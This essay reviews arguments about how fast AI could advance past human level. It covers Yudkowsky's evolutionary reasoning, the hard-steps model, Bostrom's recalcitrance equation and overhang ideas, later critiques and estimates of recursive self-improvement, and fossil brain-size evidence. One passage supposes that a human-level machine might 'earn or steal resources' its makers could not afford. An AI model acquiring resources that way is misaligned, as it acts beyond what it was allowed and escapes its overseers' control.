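Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource. If a new bulb halves the cost of an hour of light, a household that triples its hours of lighting spends one and a half times as much. In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky singled out the idea as new and stressed that brain growth is evidence about the value of larger brains, not a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size.

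The inference is good evidence that the returns on thinking did not collapse while brains were growing. It also counts against the view that each step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the top of the human range, did not need a brain even twice the normal size. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that the argument gives no figure for the returns.

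Brains could also grow for reasons other than better wiring. More plentiful food would make a large brain easier to sustain, and cleverer rivals would make it more useful. In an arms race between hominids, intelligence could become more valuable every generation without becoming any easier to improve, so brain growth may not show how easy intelligence is to improve, which is what AI developers need to know.

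Larger brains seem to have become less important late in human evolution. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Difficult births could explain why heads stopped growing, but many mothers have survived giving birth to people with larger heads than average. Yudkowsky concluded that there had been no strong selection for larger brains very recently, and thought it plausible that the returns to brain size had levelled off. If so, they levelled off close to human level, the region that matters most to his argument. However, the change might only reflect a fall in how much thinking ability, such as that of von Neumann, who had one child, helped people reproduce.

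### Why one species is so far ahead

Yudkowsky also argued from the fact that one species dominates the cognitive niche, a way of life that depends on outthinking prey and rivals. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder to evolve than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would have time to catch up. Full grammar, for example, should then have taken our ancestors far longer to evolve than protolanguage, which has words but no grammar, and chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the meantime. Poison shows the pattern he would expect in that case, since many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

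A dominant species can eliminate its competitors. Shulman and Bostrom noted that all other hominids are extinct and that humans now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If intelligent species usually eliminate their competitors, most will be alone even where intelligence evolves easily.

A team of earth scientists and astronomers developed the same point in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominids or other primates before our species "pulled up the ladder". Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If so, humans had a close competitor and eliminated it.

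Yudkowsky's expectation also assumes that chimpanzees were under pressure to become cleverer in the same way. A species that does well by climbing trees and eating fruit has no need to develop grammar, even if grammar would be easy to evolve. The absence of a second intelligent species is therefore weak evidence about returns, much weaker than the growth of brains. In 2018 Christiano raised a broader objection, that evolution had mostly not been selecting for the abilities that AI developers want.

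### Gains that come only once

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but the more of this difference is due to large populations and writing, the less of it is due to better brains. If population and writing account for much of the difference, an AI with a better brain than ours might gain much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

Yudkowsky set out this objection as a long exchange between two sides. The side defending better brains replies that chimpanzees could not use shared knowledge as humans do. Even chimpanzees with linked brains, able to pass skills directly to one another, would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Language and individual intelligence work together, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

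The critic answers that speech and writing still changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries, and that a species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once. The defender replies that humans may have only just crossed this threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly through talk and years of schooling, whereas thousands of brilliant AI systems might copy whole skills directly to one another.

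The critic then argues that the first small amount of sharing may have brought most of the benefit. In a simple model, everyone can use a fraction c of everyone else's thinking, so the best-informed person among n people has the equivalent of about 1 + cn people's thought. A thousand people who share 1 per cent reach 11, which beats the 1 reached by 100 million people who share nothing. But a thousand people who share everything reach only about 1,000, far less than the roughly one million reached by 100 million who share 1 per cent. For a population of 100 million, going from no sharing to 1 per cent multiplies the result by about a million, and going from there to perfect sharing multiplies it by only another hundred.

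A factor of a hundred is still large. The defender can also reply that the printing press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if speech were the one great threshold.

Another possible threshold is generality, the ability to think about any subject. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a fictional theorem that any mind at the human level can understand everything that can be understood. This resembles a result in computer science that any computer of a certain basic kind can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.

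Yudkowsky thought this objection much weaker than the one about language. With unlimited time and paper, someone who cannot understand linear algebra could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand. That person still would not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would. By the same standard, an immortal mouse would already count as fully general.

Yudkowsky accepted that hominids had crossed thresholds of some kind. He doubted that such a young species was 99 per cent of the way over any of them, and doubted even more that we had already crossed every important one. In a sense every improvement happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people keep inventing new things. He also admitted that records of growth do little to confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

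This reply is effective against the claim that human intelligence is near a ceiling. Yudkowsky also had other good reasons to reject that claim, since people cannot run long calculations without error or rewrite their own brains, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But showing that better minds are possible does not show how much work it would take to build them. If language produced most of the advantage humans have over chimpanzees, that advantage is weak evidence of how much the next improvement in brain design would help, even if many improvements remain.

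### From evolution to engineering

Even if we knew exactly which steps were easy for natural selection, we would not know which will be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky connected the two by arguing that every stage should be easier for engineers, because natural selection has no foresight and discards most useful mutations. He compared it to a car industry that takes a thousand generations to adopt each 2 per cent improvement to its engines, and adopts only 4 per cent of such improvements.

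Foresight makes some designs, such as the wheel, easier to reach. Freely rotating wheels can be highly efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. For an animal to evolve a wheel, it would need a series of useful intermediate forms, and such forms are rare. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it directly. Yudkowsky therefore expected the engineers' difficulty curve to lie below natural selection's at every point, even though natural selection had a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

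Shulman and Bostrom were more cautious about this step. They pointed out that it depends on confidence in engineers, which needs separate evidence because the history of evolution does not show how good engineers are.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether engineers could repeat evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The case for AI therefore had to rely on engineers finding better methods.

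To test his own view, Yudkowsky imagined engineers taking 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another 90 years to match *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us, and most of the brain was already in place by then. He described human intelligence as icing on a cake that humans share with chimpanzees. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might go faster still if the early AI was unusually good at programming, as chess programs are unusually good at chess.

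He admitted, however, that one curve can lie below another and still have a different shape. Natural selection took at least 560 million years to get from tiny wormlike animals with primitive nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If engineers took 80 years over the first stretch and 90 over the second, they would be about seven million times as fast as natural selection on the first and 20,000 times as fast on the second. Both stretches would be far easier for them than for natural selection, as Yudkowsky's rule requires, but the last stretch would still be slow.

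Yudkowsky thought this outcome improbable because it requires a particular irregularity for which he saw no evidence, but there is some reason to expect it. Shulman and Bostrom noted that much of natural selection was for things such as cell chemistry and defences against parasites, which engineers can ignore. If selection acted more strongly on brains in the last few million years, as Yudkowsky thought likely, a larger share of recent selection was for solutions to problems that engineers do have to solve. Both points suggest that the last stretch would be harder for engineers, relative to the early stretch, than the time evolution took for each implies.

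He also said that if the 80-and-90-year history came true, he would be shocked at first, then suppose that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, much as they had matched people at chess. This exception is important because AI developers have mostly tried to reproduce particular abilities rather than recreate our ancestors' brains in order. Yudkowsky's cake-and-icing comparison applies only if developers build something with the same layers as the human brain.

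### Whether our planet was lucky

The argument also assumes that human evolution was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom contrasted two worlds, one where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life and another where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both worlds, everyone who studies the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

Philosophers disagree about what people can learn in such a position. Shulman and Bostrom explained the dispute with a coin toss that creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Suppose you wake up in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but would have only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so the probability of heads is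 100/101. Another view adds the self-indication assumption, that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, but your room number is 100 times as likely to be in the first ten after heads, so the two outcomes end up equally likely.

The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution so strongly that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. Many people find this hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was. Other clues then matter, such as abilities that evolved more than once and the dates of the main steps.

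Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Complex learning therefore evolved more than once from simple nervous systems, which suggests that this step was not extraordinarily hard. But no other surviving animal has reached human-level intelligence. In slides on the subject, Shulman allowed for three possibilities. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals are capable of complex learning, it may be a hard step beyond chimpanzees and crows, or the common ancestor may, by unusual luck, have had a kind of brain that was easy to extend.

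### Hard steps and picked locks

The term "hard step" comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines it as a step that is "against the odds within the allowed time". In 1983, Carter noticed that humans had taken a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he reasoned, we should probably find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that Earth is a rare exception.

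Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from Hanson that illustrates the consequences. Five locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average, but each lockpicker has only one hour to open all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but nobody could tell which of the other three normally takes a hundred hours, and a lock that normally took a million years would look the same.

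When two locks take much longer to open on average than the time available, their difficulty changes how many people succeed but hardly changes how long the successful ones spend on each lock. This is because success within such a short time is about equally likely to come at any moment. If the locks have average times A and B, the probability density of opening them after a and b hours is (1/A)e^(−a/A) × (1/B)e^(−b/B). Both exponentials are close to 1 because a and b are much smaller than A and B, so the density is about 1/(AB) whatever a and b are.

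If evolution had to pass several hard steps, observers on a planet where it succeeded should therefore find those steps spread roughly evenly through the planet's history, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of its habitable period. This limits how many hard steps there can have been. Among planets that complete n hard steps in a habitable lifetime T, a fraction of about (t/T)ⁿ finish by time t. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left. About one successful planet in five would finish as early as ours did if there were seven hard steps, but fewer than one in a billion would if there were a hundred.

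Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all and the last was recent, the other four should fall at random over 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them also fell within the last six million years is about half of 1 per cent.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short for even one hard step. He called the evolution from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence "apparently smooth sailing" for natural selection. He thought a hard step was unlikely, though not quite impossible, even in the 50 million years since our ancestors were at the level of mice.

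His conclusion follows if the step could begin only when *Australopithecus* appeared. Evolution would then have had about a billion years to complete it, and finishing in the first few million would be a surprising coincidence. But if many kinds of clever animal could have taken the step over the past 50 or 100 million years, the short time it seemed to take is no evidence that it was easy. Whichever lineage took it would produce observers soon afterwards, so observers would always find that the last step was recent. Carter's original list of possible hard steps included a "final breakthrough in cerebral development", at the same stage that Yudkowsky thought was easy.

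Yudkowsky also suggested that if evolution had to pass a hard step before mice, many different AI systems might get stuck at the same point below mouse level, and the first to get past it might then advance quickly. He had little confidence in this prediction. He thought such a barrier would probably not stop engineers for good, because they could study real mice and copy whatever their systems lacked.

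The evidence for hard steps is still disputed. Mills and colleagues proposed that there may have been none, and that each major step in evolution had to wait for the Earth to become suitable. Humans need at least half of today's atmospheric oxygen, a level the planet reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this account, humans arrived late because the environment changed slowly, and their evolution did not require extraordinary luck. That would support Yudkowsky's reading of the last few million years, although oxygen alone cannot explain why humans took another 400 million years to appear.

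In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepted that any one of the steps might have been delayed until conditions were right. He objected that this does not explain why the steps are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the habitable time that remains. Luck in passing several hard steps would explain both. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) applies the same caution to the origin of life, whose early date may reflect which planets have observers and may be weak evidence of how easily life begins.

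In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) give the most direct challenge to Yudkowsky's claim that the final stretch was smooth. They conjecture that evolution had two exceptionally hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are each useless without the other, so the two have to develop together and keep each other stable. If language was that hard, the few million years between apes and humans show how quickly one lucky lineage crossed the threshold, but are almost no evidence of how long the crossing would usually take. Engineers would have an advantage over natural selection, because they can study existing language users and their writing.

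## 2014: Bostrom's account of how hard the next improvement is

Evolution may give some evidence of how hard minds are to improve. But the speed of AI progress also depends on how much work goes into it, and AI may one day do much of that work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) combined difficulty and effort in a simple equation to consider how long machines would take to get from human level to far beyond it.

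Bostrom defines the takeoff as beginning when a machine matches a typical adult who has the information and tools common in rich countries, and ending when it far exceeds the combined intellect of all humanity. He fixed both standards at their 2014 levels so they would not shift if people became more capable.

A slow takeoff (decades or centuries) would leave time to train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff (months or years), governments would have to rely on existing institutions. In a fast takeoff (days or less), people might notice nothing unusual until it was over.

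Bostrom admitted that neither a fast nor a moderate takeoff has any precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still thought a slow takeoff was unlikely, so his case depends on reasons to think AI is different.

### Four growth curves from one equation

In Bostrom's equation, dI/dt = O/R, I is the machine's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the machine), and R is recalcitrance. In *Superintelligence 6*, her reading group's session on this chapter, Katja Grace called the equation true by definition. Recalcitrance is defined as optimisation power divided by the rate of improvement, so the equation predicts nothing until someone specifies how O and R change.

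Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows by 0.1 a year. Its later growth depends on what happens to effort and recalcitrance as it improves:

| Effort | Recalcitrance | Intelligence after t years | Years to double | Years to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 1 + 0.1t | 10 | 90 |
| Proportional to I | Constant | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 | 23 |
| Proportional to I | Falls as 1/I | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5 | 9 |
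| Proportional to I | Rises as I² | √(1 + 0.2t) | 15 | 495 |

With constant effort and recalcitrance, intelligence grows linearly. If the machine does the work and recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = 0.1·I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = 0.1·I², and intelligence goes to infinity after ten years. If recalcitrance rises as I², then dI/dt = 0.1/I, and intelligence keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

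After one year, all four machines are between 1.095 and 1.111, so early measurements would barely distinguish an explosion from slow growth over five centuries. In the last three rows, the machine puts all its intelligence into improving itself, and only recalcitrance differs. These rows belong to the same family of equations as Yudkowsky's keyhole, and growth is steadily exponential only if recalcitrance stays exactly constant. So people can agree that AI will improve itself and still disagree about whether that leads to an explosion.

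The answer also depends on how one measures intelligence. In the exponential row, if we measure the machine by the logarithm of I, its score rises by only 0.1 a year while effort grows exponentially. Recalcitrance therefore rises exponentially on this scale, although the machine itself is the same. Bostrom acknowledged that his equation was only qualitative until someone specified the units. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that he said too little about what intelligence is.

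In Bostrom's own illustration, a machine's capability, I, at first doubles every 18 months while people put in a constant effort, c. This implies that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine further, falls as 1/I. The machine then reaches what he called the "crossover", where it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does, and its growth follows dI/dt = (c + I)·I. From that point, capability doubles in 7.5 months and rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months, although Bostrom noted that physical limits would eventually stop the growth.

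This result depends heavily on the assumption that human effort stays constant. Bostrom took the 18-month figure from trends in computing, and acknowledged in a note that the chip industry had also been spending more and employing more people. He thought that advances in software might make up the difference.

Suppose instead that human effort doubled every 18 months and recalcitrance stayed constant. Capability would follow the same curve up to the crossover. But if human effort kept growing at that pace, capability would rise only about 3.4-fold in the 18 months after the crossover. Forecasters therefore need a record of effort as well as progress to tell the two cases apart.

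### Why the next step might be easy

Bostrom considered it very unsafe to assume that going from human to superhuman ability must be harder than reaching human ability. He accepted that people often make the easiest improvements first. Better diet, for example, raises intelligence mainly by curing severe deficiencies, and most countries have already done that. But some tasks get easier again towards the end, as a jigsaw puzzle does when few pieces remain.

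His clearest example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain. The first emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines and great advances in interpreting their images. After that, programmers could try adding neurons to different regions and see what happened. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to plummet at this point, then rise again once programmers had made the easy improvements.

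A commenter in Grace's group suggested that scanning may seem the larger job only because researchers have already broken it into many known sub-problems. We can also learn little about ordinary AI from the example, because ordinary AI is software from the start and has no scanning stage to complete.

Bostrom suggested that developers of ordinary AI might be missing one key insight. If everything else were ready when they found it, their system could leap from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels between, which would be a discontinuity. This case resembles Yudkowsky's example of a machine that needs one last gear.

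The reading group's objection was that this could happen in any field but rarely does on a large scale. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the related idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. Developers may also already have the algorithm, in today's neural networks, and mainly need more hardware. In that case, they found it without causing a leap in capability. The argument needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple, or that a crucial piece is still missing.

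Bostrom also imagined an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised methods and one that can reason generally. The AI uses whichever part gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part scores 50 and gains one point a year, while the general part scores 10 and gains ten. For more than four years, the AI improves by only one point a year. Then the general part overtakes the specialised one, and the AI starts to improve by ten points a year.

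As the reading group pointed out, the general part was easy to improve all along, so the example shows how observers can mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why recalcitrance would be low. The rise would still be steep for anyone who saw only the finished product, though developers who tested the general part separately would have years of warning.

### Progress that people overlook

Bostrom's other reason for suspecting that people overestimate recalcitrance came from Yudkowsky. Bostrom quoted a 2008 passage in which AI seems to leap from "infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month, and he printed a version of the scale of minds. He added that the scale was a single line only for convenience, and that a profile of many abilities would work equally well.

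If observers see no progress while AI goes from mouse level to chimpanzee level, they will think that years of work achieved nothing and that AI is extremely hard to improve. Correcting this mistake gives a better estimate of recalcitrance below human level, but it does not show that recalcitrance falls at human level or stays low above it.

In the caption to the diagram, Bostrom wrote that building a machine as smart as a village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving it until it was much smarter than any human. This leaves room for a slow takeoff. If the first stage took 80 years and the second took 40, the caption would be correct, but the takeoff would still be slow by Bostrom's own definition.

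Elsewhere Bostrom was more cautious than Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had expected self-improvement either to peter out or to explode. Bostrom thought it hard to predict how difficult the first human-level AI would be to improve. He called the shape of recalcitrance in this region "not yet well characterized" and concluded that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". He also thought economists' growth models offered useful ideas but not reliable forecasts.

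### Unused hardware and unread text

Bostrom thought that even if algorithms were hard to improve, a human-level machine might gain capability quickly from an overhang, a stock of hardware or knowledge it could use at once. If the first such machine ran on a personal computer, a million dollars could buy thousands of times as much computing power. Specialised chips might multiply its performance by another ten or a hundred.

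The content overhang was what people had already written. Bostrom imagined a machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at computer speed. It would start with less knowledge than an adult but much better memory, so its overall ability might be roughly human. Within a few weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress and know far more than any person.

Grace's group asked why a machine that could read so fast had not already read most of the internet while it was learning to read. The same question applies to hardware. If extra computers are cheap and useful, developers should already have bought them to improve earlier systems. AI Impacts makes this point too, and expects that a human-level system would already be using a great deal of hardware.

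The group considered two replies. The first is that weaker systems may be unable to read at all, so the library becomes useful only when a new algorithm arrives. This assumes a sudden advance in algorithms, which the overhang was supposed to help explain. The second is that a human-level machine might earn or steal resources that its makers could not afford. This is more plausible if the makers are a few people in a basement than if they are a large, well-funded project.

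Bostrom himself noted that the first human-level machine might come from a large project whose supercomputers would be expensive to multiply. The leading AI companies now fit that description. A company that already spends billions of dollars on computing cannot easily buy a thousand times more.

A better version of the hardware argument is that training an AI system usually takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could run a huge number of copies of it. AI Impacts replies that these copies would mostly replace copies of a slightly worse system. Replacing a million copies at 95 per cent of human ability with a million at 100 per cent would be a modest gain.

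This reply is weaker for long jobs that a single mistake would ruin. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 50-step job about 8 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 60 per cent of the time. A modest improvement could therefore make many copies useful at once, and their owners would have reason to quickly switch computers over to running them.

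Something like this has happened at OpenAI. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. An owner can thus create a temporary overhang by reassigning existing computers to a new job, but only until all of them have been reassigned.

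The history of language models counts strongly against the content overhang as Bostrom described it. In his account, a machine first learns to read and then reads the library. Language models instead learn to read by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, and developers have trained the largest ones on much of what is publicly available. The models' abilities grew over several generations as developers gave them more text and computing power.

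Some of the overhang may remain. Bostrom allowed that a machine might have seen the text but not yet be able to digest it. A better learning method might extract more from the same text. Companies also hold private records, and AI systems can learn from the results of their own work. A commenter in Grace's group observed that people gain much of their skill through practice and setbacks, which reading cannot replace.

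However, content could make further progress harder if developers run short of good text. Cunningham and colleagues list scarce data as a possible bottleneck, though they also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic improvements make better use of existing data.

Bostrom thought an algorithm overhang was less likely but gave neural networks as a possible example. Researchers had set them aside because they needed too much computing power, then returned to them when fast graphics chips made them practical.

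### More effort before and after the crossover

A fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance if effort grows quickly enough. Bostrom expected effort to grow in two phases. First, a promising human-level machine would attract money, researchers and computers. After the crossover, the machine would do most of the work of improving itself, and every gain in its ability would add to the effort.

More money does not always bring faster progress. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell. Several measures of progress showed surprisingly little relationship to the funding, and some followed almost straight lines. This is only one example, and Grace chose it partly because its funding was likely to have varied.

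Grace also used Google as an example to show how far most organisations are from a crossover. If Google makes searching 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback becomes strong only when a product does a large part of the work of improving itself.

Grace set out Bostrom's argument in ten steps. She thought the most controversial was that either progress would already be explosive before the crossover or the crossover would be close. Another step requires recalcitrance not to grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance give little support to this step, because most of them concern human level itself and an overhang can be used up only once. The table shows that rising recalcitrance would matter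 most during this later stage.

### Limits to self-improvement

Benthall (2015) argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. If effort and recalcitrance both grow in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out, and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom had discussed rising recalcitrance, although Benthall wrote that he had overlooked it. Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff could still happen if recalcitrance rose only moderately and effort grew fast enough.

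Benthall's more original argument concerned prediction, which almost every intelligent task requires. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H)/P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H), the prior, is the probability before seeing the data. Benthall identified four ways to predict better:

- Calculate the rule more accurately, which stops helping once the calculation is perfect.
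- Calculate it faster, which the hardware limits.
- Start with a better prior, which a machine cannot choose intelligently without evidence.
- Obtain better data, which requires interaction with the outside world.

Benthall concluded that a machine could not improve much by rewriting its own software, and would mainly need more hardware and data. He therefore thought policy should focus on those resources.

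The first two limits are real but may be far away. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most realistic problems, so a machine might improve its approximations enormously before reaching perfection. Bostrom also expected machines to acquire more hardware, which is consistent with Benthall's argument. The point about data is stronger, because a machine that has to run an experiment or wait for a result cannot always get the result sooner by thinking faster. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected, in Grace's summary, that a faster thinker would soon have to wait for slower processes.

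Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software could drive a rapid takeoff even if new chips arrived slowly. But software research needs computers for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if researchers and computing power depend heavily on each other, adding millions of AI researchers would help little once computing power ran short. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure this dependence have so far been inconclusive.

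### Putting numbers on the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues replaced Bostrom's general intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency speeds up further discoveries by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates without extra people or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation in which efficiency and research inputs each triple every year. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. For the feedback to sustain itself, each point would have to make AI research roughly 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, k would be about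 0.6, below the required 1.

The 9 per cent figure is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. In one survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while a report from Anthropic put the figure at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues also found signs that the gain per point was increasing, so the feedback could become self-sustaining, although it was too weak for that when they wrote.

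It might then weaken again. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves one part of the work, but further gains then depend on progress in another.

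Feedback also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "frontier hardness", which is closely related to recalcitrance, the strength of the feedback, and the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. Bostrom's equation has no delay, which helps explain how he could imagine doubling times of seconds. If each new system needs months of training and testing before it can help build the next, the early rounds will take months, though progress may still be explosive.

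## What fossils, brains and tools show about how fast humans changed

The case for a steep rise rests partly on claims about human evolution that researchers can check. Yudkowsky's scale of minds, which Bostrom borrowed, puts chimpanzees and people far apart, and Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors' intelligence did not rise more slowly as it approached ours. Skulls show when brains grew, comparisons with living apes show what changed inside them, and stone tools show some of what their makers could do.

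### Brain growth over three million years

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the following averages, several of which are based on very few skulls.

| Species | When it lived | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 405 | – |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
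| *Homo ergaster* | About 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | About 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | Until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* | Late in the last ice age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* | Today | 1,330 | Over 500 |

Brains grew 1.85-fold from *A. afarensis* to *H. ergaster*, which many researchers treat as an early African form of *H. erectus*, and another 1.8-fold from *H. ergaster* to ice-age *H. sapiens*. Each step took a little under two million years. As Yudkowsky assumed, proportional growth did not slow down, although brain volume is only a rough guide to ability. But his dates made the later stretch look relatively faster than it was. He put 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *H. erectus*, but the oldest *Australopithecus* fossils are only about 4.2 million years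 old, which makes the gap about 2.4 million years.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether hominin brain size grew steadily or in steps. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) tested six patterns of change on skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. The sample was 94 fossils, according to *the progressive evolution of human brain size* (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2018). The patterns included steady growth, random drift, no change, and no change followed by one of the others. Steady growth fitted best by a wide margin.

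The average brain size in a group of species can increase because brains grow within a species, a larger-brained species appears, or a smaller-brained one dies out. Du and colleagues found that growth within species accounted for 88 per cent of the total increase when they divided the fossils into few species, and 64 per cent when they divided them into many.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar conclusion from 285 skulls. The ages, body weights and family relationships of these fossils are uncertain, so the researchers ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. They found that brains grew relative to body size within species, and that this growth was faster in later species. This counts against the older view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change.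 *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that growth accelerated.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 specimens and found four phases. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which uses 193 fossils, also finds very slow growth until about two million years ago. Du and colleagues could not have detected Gingerich's four phases, because their models allowed for at most one change of pattern.

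Tattersall and colleagues think that most of the growth in brain size came when new species appeared. East African skulls show no consistent increase between about two million and 900,000 years ago, but *H. heidelbergensis* had a much larger brain when it appeared about 600,000 years ago. Part of this disagreement is about classification. If a researcher divides a single lineage with steadily growing brains into an earlier and a later species, the growth will seem to have come with the new species.

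The rise in brain size before *H. heidelbergensis* is the closest this record comes to a jump, but it falls in a gap of about 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations, which is long enough for gradual change. Gingerich's two phases of growth were even longer. The skulls therefore suggest gradual growth with some faster periods, and give little support to a sudden threshold in brain size.

### Whether selection or difficulty set the pace

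Yudkowsky wanted to know how much selection each improvement had taken, which cannot be worked out from the dates alone. Du and colleagues calculated how fast brains would have grown under steady selection of a typical strength. In their model, brain size grows by a factor of (1 + βe)ᵗ over t generations, where β is the strength of selection and e is how readily the trait responds to it. They set β at 0.28, a typical value from studies of many traits, and e at 0.00006, from measurements of modern people. At these values, brains would grow by a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years, or about 11,100 generations, and would triple in size in about 1.8 million years. The growth they measured within lineages was slower than this in every period but one.

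Gingerich estimated that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, similar to the rate biologists find for traits in living species. Over the 3.2 million years, brain size increased by about 13 standard deviations. If every generation's change had been an increase, this would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population could sustain that rate, because it would soon run short of useful genetic variation. But the comparison suggests that brains could have grown much faster than they did.

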